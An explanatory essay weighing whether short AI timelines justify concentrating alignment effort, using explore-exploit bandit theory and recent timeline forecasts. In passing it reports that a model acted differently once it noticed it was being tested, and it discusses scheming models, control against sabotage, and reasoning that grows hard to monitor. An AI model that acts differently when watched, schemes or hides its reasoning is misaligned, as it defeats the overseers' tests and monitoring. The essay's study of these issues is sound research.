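# Whether short AI timelines justify concentrating effort on the most promising alignment agendas

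## The argument for concentrating when time is short

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Developers train a large neural network on text, and then on feedback about its answers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The resulting system can pass every test and still do something unwanted in a situation that nobody tried. Much of the research is concerned with transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress. If a system that powerful worked against its developers, they might not get a second attempt at aligning it.

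An alignment agenda is a line of research meant to yield a method for making AI systems act as intended, with its own assumptions and open problems. There are dozens of them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, organises some 800 links to this work. Five agendas give an idea of the spread:

- Iterative alignment trains a finished model further, nudging its outputs until it behaves better.
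- Control assumes that a model may already be working against its developers, and looks for procedures that get useful work out of it while blocking sabotage.
- Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge, such as hacking skills or virology, from a trained model.
- Mechanistic interpretability, in its ambitious form, tries to reverse-engineer the network completely, so that people can see why it does what it does.
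- Debate sets AI models to argue against each other, so that a human judge can assess answers that would be too hard to check alone.

Nobody yet knows which of these agendas will work, partly because they rest on different guesses about future systems, and the evidence on those guesses is still incomplete. Iterative alignment makes sense if, among other things, models can't easily deceive people without practice. Arb Research classes unlearning as an agenda for a pessimistic case and control as one for the worst case.

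The other difficulty is that the systems that matter most do not exist yet, so researchers have to test their methods on today's models, which can mislead them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the measured rate of misbehaviour dropped to zero when the AI company Anthropic ran its alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with noticing, misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8 percent. The original score mostly reflected the model's response to being tested, so it would have been a poor basis for ranking alignment methods.

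### Exploring and exploiting

Someone who does not know which option is best can explore, which means spending effort to find out how good an uncertain option is, or exploit, which means spending it on the option that looks best on present evidence. For example, the data scientist Chris Stucchio, quoted in the magazine Spiegeloog, tends to try new restaurants after moving to a city and go back to old favourites before leaving it.

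Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026), in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, express this habit as an exact rule, which they reconstructed from Richard Feynman's notes from the 1970s. A visitor has *n* dinners left in a city, counting tonight's. Every restaurant has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the visitor learns it only by eating there. The visitor wants the highest total quality over all the dinners. The best policy is to try new places until one exceeds the threshold √*n* / (√*n* + 1), then eat there every remaining night. The threshold is 0.84 with 28 nights left, 0.73 with seven, and 0.5 on the last night, which is the quality of an average restaurant.

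To see where the threshold comes from, suppose the visitor's favourite scores 0.75. A new place scores 0.5 on average, so trying one lowers tonight's expected score by 0.25. One time in four the new place turns out better than the favourite, by 0.125 on average, which makes an expected gain of about 0.03 on every later night. Over 27 later nights, the total gain is more than three times tonight's loss. Over six, it is only three quarters of the loss, so the visitor should stay with the favourite, even though the restaurants and what the visitor knows about them are the same in both cases.

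People seem to reason this way without instruction. Christian and colleagues gave the problem to 2,520 participants, who steadily lowered their standard for settling as the nights ran out and came close to the best possible result. They did explore somewhat more in the first few nights than a steady decline would predict. This tendency may be partly why the same inference feels so natural when applied to research.

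### The argument step by step

In the alignment version, agendas take the place of restaurants, and the dinners become the months left before somebody builds transformative AI. Those months are the horizon: the time, or the number of trials, left before the result is needed. People with short timelines believe that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. From there the argument runs as follows:

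1. Information about which agenda is best is worth more the longer researchers can use it.
2. Little time is left in which to use it.
3. Researchers can already tell which agenda is best.
4. Effort moved to that agenda will bring it to a usable method sooner.
5. Therefore researchers should move most of their effort to that agenda.

The point about information comes from the restaurant problem. Christian and Griffiths give it as general advice, in a line that the blog Farnam Street quotes: "Explore when you will have time to use the resulting knowledge". The advice holds in Feynman's problem because the visitor collects a payoff every night, so a bad dinner is a loss. An alignment method may matter only when somebody needs it, and a failed trial before then uses time and money but doesn't lose a payoff. How far the advice applies to alignment research depends on whether the research has payoffs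 along the way or only when a method is needed.

That little time is left is a forecast, and a reader can accept the rest of the argument while rejecting it.

The claim that researchers can already tell which agenda is best assumes they know much more than Feynman's visitor ever needs to know. The visitor knows a restaurant's exact quality after one meal. After a year on an agenda, a researcher has some encouraging results on present-day models and a list of open problems, but still does not know the agenda's promise, meaning the probability that it would give a usable method if enough people worked on it.

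Even if the reasoning about exploring and exploiting is right, it doesn't show that extra effort speeds up an agenda. The restaurant example has no equivalent of this effect, since a dish tastes no better when more people order it. How much extra effort helps depends on how the research gets done: it will speed up an agenda that is short of engineers, but it will do much less for one whose steps must follow one another.

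One objection to concentrating is that the ranking of agendas may be so unreliable that today's favourite is little better than a random pick. Another is that the favourite may fail, and a field that had put everything into it would have nothing else ready. A third is that keeping a few people on the alternatives lets the field switch to them if the evidence changes.

A further objection applies if "the best agenda" means the best one that could be ready in time. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who is convinced that no near-term approach can reduce the danger. On that assumption, effort on near-term approaches is useless, and slower projects are the better choice even if they probably won't finish. The logic is sound, but the assumption is strong, because ruling out every near-term approach takes about as much confidence as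 identifying the one that will succeed. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, reaches a similar conclusion without that assumption, arguing that later AI researchers could pick up an unfinished agenda.

### Who has put short-timeline work first

People were acting on some version of this reasoning before the current boom in AI agents. Kidd (2023), in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI timelines*, describes newcomers to the field who came to believe in short timelines and immediately dropped everything to work on agendas that might produce results soon. Kidd worried that many of them did not yet have the skills to make a difference that quickly.

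One reader of that post applied an explore-then-exploit rule to a whole career. The rule, which comes from the problem of hiring the best of a series of candidates, is to spend roughly the first 37 percent of the time only exploring. With a forecast of 15 years to go, that meant five or six years of exploring if the count started then, about three if four earlier years of learning and software work also counted, and less than one if a computer science degree counted too.

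Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a more detailed case in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He imagines a company that fully expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will carry out any safety plan that delays it by no more than three months, and he asks what that plan should be. His main request is that AI companies publish detailed answers, so that governments, academics and civil society can criticise them. Readers need not share the forecast, but Hobbhahn thinks they should give it a chance of, say, more than 10 percent, and that this is enough to make a plan necessary.

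Hobbhahn also sketches a minimum plan, which conservatively assumes that no agenda will produce a major breakthrough and that researchers will work with improved versions of the tools they already have. Its two basic aims are to prevent anyone from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research is not scheming successfully. Scheming successfully means covertly working against its developers without their catching or stopping it.

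The top layer of priorities serves those aims. Companies should keep models reasoning in text that people can read, monitor that reasoning closely, develop control for when the text stops being readable, find out when and why models scheme, and build better tests and security. The second layer includes improved near-term training methods, continued work on interpretability and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check), more openness about companies' safety reasoning, and a stronger safety culture.

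Hobbhahn says that working out the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet" when time is short. But the post also asks people to keep working on them, and Hobbhahn would love to be proved wrong about how far a plan can rely on them. The plan also draws on more than one method. Hobbhahn calls it a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach, and thinks a better version would combine measures based on strong evidence that their failures are uncorrelated, so that one catches what another misses. That requires several working methods, which is hard to reconcile with moving most effort to a single agenda.

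One reader pointed out in a reply that Hobbhahn's list also assumes governments would not react in time. Without that assumption, explaining the risks to senior policymakers and preparing governments for emergencies would count as short-timeline work too.

Other writers defend the priority on grounds of leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if a given timeline turns out to be correct. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that if transformative AI comes soon, fewer people will have had the chance to help, so each person's contribution matters more. Delaney adds that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work later is easier than the reverse, but also lists opposing considerations and finds it hard to say how they balance. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) is more sceptical, because longer timelines give the field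 time to grow and to understand the problem better. Even so, it concludes that work against an AI takeover probably has the highest leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, with hands-on work at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end. Short timelines most favour detailed plans built on techniques that are ready to use. None of this bears on how many agendas such plans should include.

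### Three claims that people run together

"Time is short, so concentrate" can mean that researchers should work on what will produce useful results soon, on fewer agendas, or on the agenda that is currently favoured. To see how much these differ, suppose 100 researchers are spread evenly over ten agendas, four of which cannot produce anything useful within three years.

The numbered argument ends by recommending three things at once: working on what pays off soon, working on fewer agendas, and working on today's favourite. Working on what pays off soon moves 40 people off the four slow agendas but leaves open how to divide all 100 among the other six. Working on fewer agendas might mean cutting those six to two, but a field could also cut the original ten to two and keep two slow ones. Working on today's favourite determines which agenda gets the most people, but the field could still put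 50 people on it and ten on each of the other five.

Short timelines largely justify favouring work that pays off soon, provided the method has to be ready when transformative AI arrives. The case for pursuing fewer agendas depends on whether effort achieves more when concentrated than when spread over several, for example because a team of thirty could solve a problem on which a team of three would make no progress. The case for backing the agenda that now looks most promising depends on how accurately agendas are ranked. Shorter timelines don't make the ranking more accurate, and if anything they leave less time to correct it.

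In his plan, Hobbhahn accepts the first of these without the other two. His preferred defence was to monitor models' written reasoning for as long as it stayed readable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. Less than two years after Hobbhahn's post, monitoring looks like a weaker defence. A company that followed his whole plan would still have control to fall back on, unlike one that adopted only monitoring.

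The teams that have moved towards near-term work have done more than narrow their focus. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly on a complete account of how neural networks function. According to Lindsey, it now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it has also taken up new research directions. This is partly because there is already demand for work such as investigating why deployed models misbehaved.

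Google DeepMind's interpretability team particularly values work that pays off within two to five years. To find it, the team does a lot of brief exploration. It tries the simplest methods first, aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if it shows no promise. The team still considers complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says that work on it need not stop. Its advice is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, who may well do more good on a near-term problem even if the field would be worse off with everyone working on such problems.

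## Asking whether research pays off along the way or only at the end

The restaurant problem is one of a family called multi-armed bandit problems, after American slang for a slot machine. A player faces several machines, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate, and must repeatedly choose which one to play. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, trace the idea to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where a doctor must pick a treatment for each new patient while still learning which treatment works. Economists apply the same model to research. In Weitzman's 1979 version, described in *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (2020), each machine is a research project with a random reward.

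A slot machine is harder to judge than one of Feynman's restaurants because its payouts are random. Even the best machine may pay nothing on the first few coins, and the player can only learn how good it is by playing it more. Slivkins points out in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that someone who only ever plays the first machine cannot learn that the second is better.

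Whether it is worth spending coins to learn about an option depends on when the payoff counts. The player collects a running payoff in every period, so each trial of a poor option means missing the payoff a better one would have brought. A final payoff depends only on the option the player holds at the end. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) makes the same distinction between "online" problems, where each action can bring an immediate payoff, and "offline" ones, where actions only gather information for a decision at the end.

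### One choice, two kinds of payoff

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a known option yields 0.5 per period. An unknown option has probability *p* = 0.2 of yielding 1 in every period, and otherwise it never yields anything. One trial reveals which is true.

If the payoff accrues in every period, trying the unknown option yields 0.2 on average, 0.3 less than the known option. One time in five, the unknown option turns out to be good, and the player then gains an extra 0.5 in every later period. The average gain is therefore 0.1 per later period, so the trial is worthwhile only if more than three periods follow it.

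In general, staying with the known option for *T* periods yields 0.5*T*. Trying the unknown option first yields *pT* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5(*T* − 1), because the player either keeps a good option for all *T* periods or loses one period and returns to the known one. Trying the unknown option first yields more exactly when *T* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 4 periods when *p* is 0.2 and 19 when *p* is 0.05.

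Bradt and colleagues solved a more general version of this problem in 1956, with one known option and one uncertain one. Their solution gives the uncertain option an index, and the player should choose it for as long as the index is higher than the known option's payoff. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains an index of this kind as the price per round that a rational player would pay for access to the option, with the right to stop at any time. In the illustrative case it works out at *pT*/(*pT* + 1 − *p*), which gives these values when *p* is 0.2:

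| Periods left | Total from the known option | Expected total from trying the unknown one first | Index of the unknown option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 0.83 |

In the last period the index is 0.2, the option's average payoff. In the other rows, the amount above 0.2 is the value of being able to use what the trial reveals. Lattimore finds the same pattern when payoffs are noisy. As the end approaches, the index falls towards the plain average of past results. With many rounds left, the amount that uncertainty adds to the index grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. An extra year therefore changes the best policy much more when two years remain than when twenty do.

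A player with a short horizon may still need to explore a good deal. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) simulated games of 30 pulls. A standard rule called UCB (for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average, then picks the highest total. It earned 23 points less than the best option would have. A version whose bonus shrank to zero by the last pull fell 22 points short. A rule that picked the current favourite nine times in ten, and otherwise chose at random, fell 36 points short. Adjusting to the horizon helped slightly, while exploring too little or too carelessly did much more harm.

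If the payoff instead comes only at the end, the player gets one trial and then makes the choice that counts. Without the trial, the best choice is the known option, worth 0.5. The trial raises the expected result to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, because the player can still go back to the known option, at no loss, if the trial fails. The gain of 0.1 is the same whether the trial takes place ten years before the choice or the day before.

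If there are several unknown options of this kind, two trials raise the expected result to 0.68 and five raise it to about 0.84. A shorter horizon leaves room for fewer trials, which lowers the expected result. But it gives the player no reason to use the remaining periods on the known option, since playing it before the end earns nothing and provides no new information. The argument for concentrating starts from the claim that information is worth more the longer one can use it. That claim holds when payoffs accrue along the way, but when only the final payoff counts, the information just has to arrive in time to inform the final choice.

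### Treating a disease and testing a cream

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms a sick participant. A company testing formulas for a cosmetic cream can measure how well each one moisturises the skin before selling any, so a bad formula matters only if the company ends up selling it.

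Failure is measured differently in each example. Cumulative regret, the right measure for the disease, is the gap between the best option's average payoff and the chosen option's, added up over all the rounds. For the cream, the right measure is simple regret, which is that gap for only the option recommended at the end. Bubeck and colleagues started thinking about simple regret because of programs that play the board game Go. Such a program has a fixed amount of computing time before each move, and simulating a bad move uses no more of that time than simulating a good one.

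One might expect a strategy that does well during the trials to make a good recommendation afterwards. Up to a point it does, but Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two aims conflict when there are at least three options. The smaller the cumulative regret that a strategy guarantees, the larger the simple regret it must risk. More exactly, suppose a strategy keeps its expected cumulative regret after *n* rounds below a constant times some function *ε*(*n*), whatever the options' success rates are. Then for any set of three or more different success rates, none of them 100 percent, there is some way of assigning the rates to the options that leaves an expected simple regret of at least

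(Δ/2) × e^(−*Dε*(*n*)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up, and *D* is a constant that depends on the rates. A smaller *ε*(*n*) makes this minimum larger.

A strategy can keep its losses low only by giving up quickly on options that look bad. In the best strategies for cumulative regret, the number of times each inferior option is tried grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Bad luck is most misleading when an option has had few trials. For example, an option that succeeds 60 percent of the time will fail three times in a row about 6 percent of the time, but ten times in a row only about once in 10,000. A player who drops options after three failures will sometimes drop the best one and never learn that it was the best.

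If the player instead tries all the options equally often and then recommends the one with the best average, simple regret falls exponentially with the number of rounds. With UCB, it falls at best polynomially, which is eventually much slower.

That comparison would seem to favour spreading trials evenly over all agendas, but Bubeck and colleagues' own conclusions are more limited. They distinguish three regimes:

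- With a large number of rounds, uniform sampling is better.
- With a moderate number, focused sampling such as UCB is better, especially when there are many options. Uniform sampling then spends most of its trials on options that are clearly out of the running.
- With a small number, little can be said. The guarantees that hold for every set of options are about equally good for both approaches.

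How many rounds count as large depends on how far apart the options are. In simulations with 20 options, Bubeck and colleagues never reached the point where uniform sampling overtakes UCB, because by then the simple regret is usually tiny, or even too small for the computer to represent. They therefore advise reading the theorem as a long-run result.

Alignment researchers are unlikely to complete enough trials to reach the long run. Suppose a fair trial of an agenda takes one team six months. Twenty teams could then complete 120 trials in three years, or six for each of 20 agendas. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wants to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, could complete nearly 80 trials by itself in that time, although a two-week trial provides less evidence. These figures would probably put the field in the moderate or small regime. If research pays off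 only at the end and the field can run few trials, it may therefore do better to test the more promising agendas more often.

Even so, focused testing is different from concentrating on the current favourite. UCB keeps returning to options with little evidence behind them because its bonus favours them. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call minimising simple regret "fundamentally different" from the usual problem and recommend other methods for it, such as dropping the weakest option after each round of equal testing.

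### When nearly greedy rules do well

The best formal case for exploiting on a short horizon comes from problems in which rewards accumulate along the way. A greedy rule always picks the option with the best record so far, so an early run of bad luck can make it abandon the best option for good. The loss then grows with every further round, without limit if the horizon is endless. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) examine how much this matters when the horizon is fixed in advance in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*.

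The regret has two parts. One comes from delayed abandonment, when the player keeps trying poor options for a while before dropping them. The other comes from settling on a worse option, and equals the probability of doing so, times the gap between that option and the best one, times the number of rounds. Many standard rules are designed to drive the probability of settling wrongly to zero, which takes continued exploration. Over a fixed horizon, the player only needs to make that probability small and can skip the rest of the exploration.

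Their own rule is greedy, except that it starts every option with some imaginary successes and trials so that a single failure doesn't ruin an option's record. Suppose, for illustration, that each option starts with three imaginary successes in three trials. Option B fails in its only real trial, so its score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Option A succeeds in 7 of its first 11 real trials, so its score is 10 out of 14, or 0.71. Because B's score is now higher, the rule tries B again. A purely greedy player would compare A's 7 out of 11 with B's 0 out of 1 and never try B again.

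Adding imaginary successes makes the player slower to drop bad options, and the loss from that delay grows roughly in proportion to the number added. But the probability of settling on a worse option falls exponentially with that number. Adding a few therefore prevents most of the serious mistakes with little delay, which is why nearly greedy rules do well.

In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with two options and 1,200 rounds, their rule, adjusted to the known horizon, averaged 4.11 fewer successes than always playing the better option. This shortfall, called regret, was 4.75 for the best of 13 established rules and 42.5 for pure greed. Across all 24 set-ups they tested, their rule's regret averaged 13.5 percent less than its strongest competitor's.

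Zhou and colleagues also derive a threshold horizon below which pure greed minimizes their upper bound on regret. With two options whose success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, their formula simplifies to *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)². The threshold is 6 rounds for rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and 24 for rates of 0.6 and 0.5. It is higher when the options are closer together because choosing the wrong one then loses less.

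Someone who favors concentrating effort could fairly cite this result, since a field may have no more than 24 serious trials left. But the result concerns a bound that Zhou and colleagues derived from an approximation, and their comparisons with other rules start at 600 rounds per option. They also conclude that the main source of regret over a fixed horizon is often committing too early. Their model counts only losses incurred along the way, so the result applies to alignment only to the extent that alignment research pays off along the way.

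### Which payoff alignment research has

Some alignment research clearly pays off along the way. Anthropic reports that it increasingly applies its interpretability methods to real models, and that translating the models' inner workings into plain language makes unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Such a tool is useful every month it runs. If a company took it out of service to try an unproven replacement, the people using the company's models would be less well protected in the meantime. As in the disease trial, a short horizon is a good reason to stay with what works.

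If an alignment method is needed only when transformative AI arrives, a failed experiment on a small research model harms nobody, as long as a working method is ready in time.

In Anthropic's "Bumpers" approach, which is designed for short timelines, developers look for warning signs of misalignment in a new model, go back and correct it if they find any, and repeat until the signs stop. The hypothesis is that the signs are fairly likely to stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that passes is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either claim, though the idea has already motivated major parts of its safety research. If the tests catch a misaligned version, developers lose only time. The benefit depends on the version that passes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading score shows that a model can pass for the wrong reason.

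Much research falls between these two cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains Google DeepMind's move towards proxy tasks, which stand in for an important safety problem and which researchers can test on today's models. Solving one may be useful immediately, and it is also evidence about whether the approach will work later, but the two are easy to confuse. A team that treats a good score as the payoff itself will be reluctant to give up a few months of good scores to try something new. If the score is only evidence about a later payoff, the team loses much less by giving up those months of good scores than it seems to.

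When research pays off both along the way and at the end, the case for trying an unknown option depends on how large the final payoff is compared with the running one. In the earlier example, the known option yields 0.5. If the option held at the end goes on to yield as much as it would in 100 ordinary periods, a trial of the unknown option still gives up 0.3 now but adds an average of 10 at the end (0.1 × 100), so it is worthwhile even in the last period. Anyone who thinks that developers may not get a second attempt at aligning transformative AI should expect the final payoff to be far larger than the payoff along the way.

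Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, analyse the case where outcomes matter both during and after an experiment. An experimenter tries several treatments on some members of a large population, then picks one for everybody else. The relative importance of the two phases affects how much of the testing should go to the apparent best treatment, but not how to divide the rest. The evidence against each of the other treatments should build up at the same rate, so close rivals need more tests than obvious failures.

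Qin and Russo warn that their results don't suit cases where the population is small, experiments are comparatively expensive, or the differences between treatments are almost undetectable. In such cases, it may be better to adopt a second-rate option quickly. Alignment research doesn't have the problem of a small population, since so much depends on the final choice, but the differences between agendas may well be almost undetectable. If a year of work on two agendas can't show which is better, the fact that research produces its value only at the end doesn't justify spending the year comparing them.

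The unknown date also matters. In the game that Bubeck and colleagues study, play can stop after any round, so the player must always have a recommendation ready. The player loses little by exploring because every option can be recommended at any time and stays exactly as good as it was at the start.

### Options that improve with work

An alignment agenda improves as people work on it, unlike a bandit option, whose quality is fixed and only revealed by trying it. So the fallback worth 0.5 may not exist yet, and the field may have to build it in the months it would otherwise spend exploring.

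Because of this, exploration has a downside even when the payoff comes only at the end. Suppose, again for illustration, that the favoured agenda starts at 0 and improves by 0.1 in each of the five periods left, reaching 0.5. Spending one period on the unknown option still finds a method worth 1 with probability 0.2, but if the trial fails, the favourite reaches only 0.4. The expected result is 0.52, so the gain from exploring has shrunk from 0.1 to 0.02. If the unknown option's chance were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected result would be 0.43 and the trial would be a mistake. Each trial also takes up a larger share of the favourite's development time when the horizon is shorter. Lost progress is therefore a better argument for concentrating than the restaurant problem.

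Improvement also makes early results harder to interpret. *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (Blum, Garicano and colleagues, 2025) studies options that get better with each trial, such as research on new technologies. No rule can guarantee more than a fraction of the best option's total reward, and that fraction shrinks with the square root of the number of options. In an example from *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem* (2024), two options improve at the same rate until half the time is gone. One then stops at 1/2, while the other can reach 1 if the player works on it from the start. The player can't tell them apart during the first half, and one who started with the wrong option has only enough time left to bring the other up to 1/2.

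## Estimating how much research time is left

The player in that last example knows how many rounds there are and can tell when half of them have gone, but nobody knows how many years of alignment research remain before transformative AI. Well-informed forecasters disagree about it by decades. Planners still need an estimate for the calculation, and they usually use a single year, either the most likely one or the median.

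The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that a single year is a bad basis for planning. One of his examples is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading figure among people with short timelines. Kokotajlo estimated when AI would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The year he thought most likely was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of it happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

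Ord also splits the forecast by US presidential term, with 28 percent falling in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Someone who prepared only for the next term because it is the most likely would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong.

Ord's own distribution is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. It estimates when transformative AI will arrive that could also take over the world if it were misaligned. He chose that threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it.

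He thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape, because so many well-informed people disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that any of the others understands the question better. Many of these people also have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, estimated when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal.

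A forecaster who has studied the evidence closely can reasonably choose not to average in everyone else's opinion, but doing so only narrows their distribution over how much research time is left.

### Forecasts from the second half of 2026

Ord still gave 2038 as his median in July 2026. Kokotajlo, meanwhile, has moved towards earlier dates. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave new forecasts for what they call the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It would probably arrive before transformative AI in Ord's sense, so his row in this table is not directly comparable with the others:

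| Forecaster and milestone | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Ord, transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, yet their 90th-percentile dates are 40 years apart. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader remarked that their forecasts had not converged even though Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

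The medians also move quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. By August the median was November 2027, about two years earlier than it had been less than eight months before. On September 30, he told a US Senate subcommittee that there is about a 50 percent chance that companies will reach a more demanding milestone, automating the whole AI research process, by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

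One method behind the August forecasts helps explain why the dates move so easily. It starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's central guess is that they work twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 1 times their unaided speed. He guesses that this gain doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder arrives when engineers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

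Nobody has a good measurement of today's speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an internal survey. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got results between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thinks they were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Using 4 and keeping Kokotajlo's other guesses moves the date to September 2027. Using 1.04, which he regards as roughly a lower bound, moves it to the spring of 2030.

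These forecasts also assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments to slow them down should add some time.

Larger groups of forecasters tend to give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, according to a comparison of AI forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). The panel's definition of AGI was AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times what a human costs. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, by contrast, predicted "AGI 2027" in October without defining the term, so it is hard to say what would make the prediction correct.

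The panel's record so far is a reason to expect earlier dates than its median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel has since raised its expectations of AI's impact in 2040.

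All this justifies moving some probability to the next few years. It is weaker evidence against the later dates, because a forecaster can be right about how fast AI is improving without knowing how much more it has to improve.

### What an uncertain deadline does to slow work

In a hypothetical example, there is a 30% chance that 2 years are left, a 40% chance that 6 years are left, and a 30% chance that 20 years are left. One agenda needs five years to produce a usable method, and another needs one year. For now, the example ignores the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research near the end, which would allow more research to be done in the time left.

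The five-year agenda has a 0.7 probability of finishing in time, so its expected value equals the quick agenda's if its method would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as valuable. Someone who plans for the median of 6 years will treat the five-year agenda as certain to finish in time, while someone who plans for 2 years will treat it as worthless.

That figure treats effort as equally useful whichever case turns out to be true. If effort in the two-year case counts double, the weights become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3. The five-year agenda still collects only the last two, or 0.7, so it now has to be 1.3/0.7, or about 1.9, times as valuable. The table gives the same calculation for other weights, and for an agenda that needs eight years:

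| Weight on effort in the two-year case | Value needed from a five-year agenda | Value needed from an eight-year agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.2 times | 2.8 times |
| Equal | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| Double | 1.9 times | 4.3 times |
| Fourfold | 2.7 times | 6.3 times |

Slower agendas therefore have a real but limited disadvantage. A five-year agenda that is twice as valuable as the quick one is still better, even when the two-year case gets double weight. An eight-year agenda needs a much larger advantage in value, mostly because it would also finish too late in the six-year case.

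Ord gives the example of writing another book, which he used to think there was no longer time to do. A book takes about five years to have much impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it and for people to read it. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5, so a new book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He had similar doubts before writing his previous book, *The Precipice*, which came out in time to have an effect.

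The 80 percent figure also doesn't include any extra weight for early scenarios. If effort in those scenarios counted double, the book would have to be 1.5 times as valuable as a quick project, instead of 1.25 times.

How valuable a long project must be to justify starting it depends heavily on whose forecast one uses. Halstead gives the Automated Coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. If its arrival were the deadline, a five-year project begun in August 2026 would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of finishing in time, so it would need to be 2.5 to 5 times as valuable as a quick one to be equally worthwhile. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would need to be more than ten times as valuable. Those multiples are too high if research can still be useful between the arrival of the Automated Coder and transformative AI, but Ord's argument for writing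 a book clearly depends on his own timelines.

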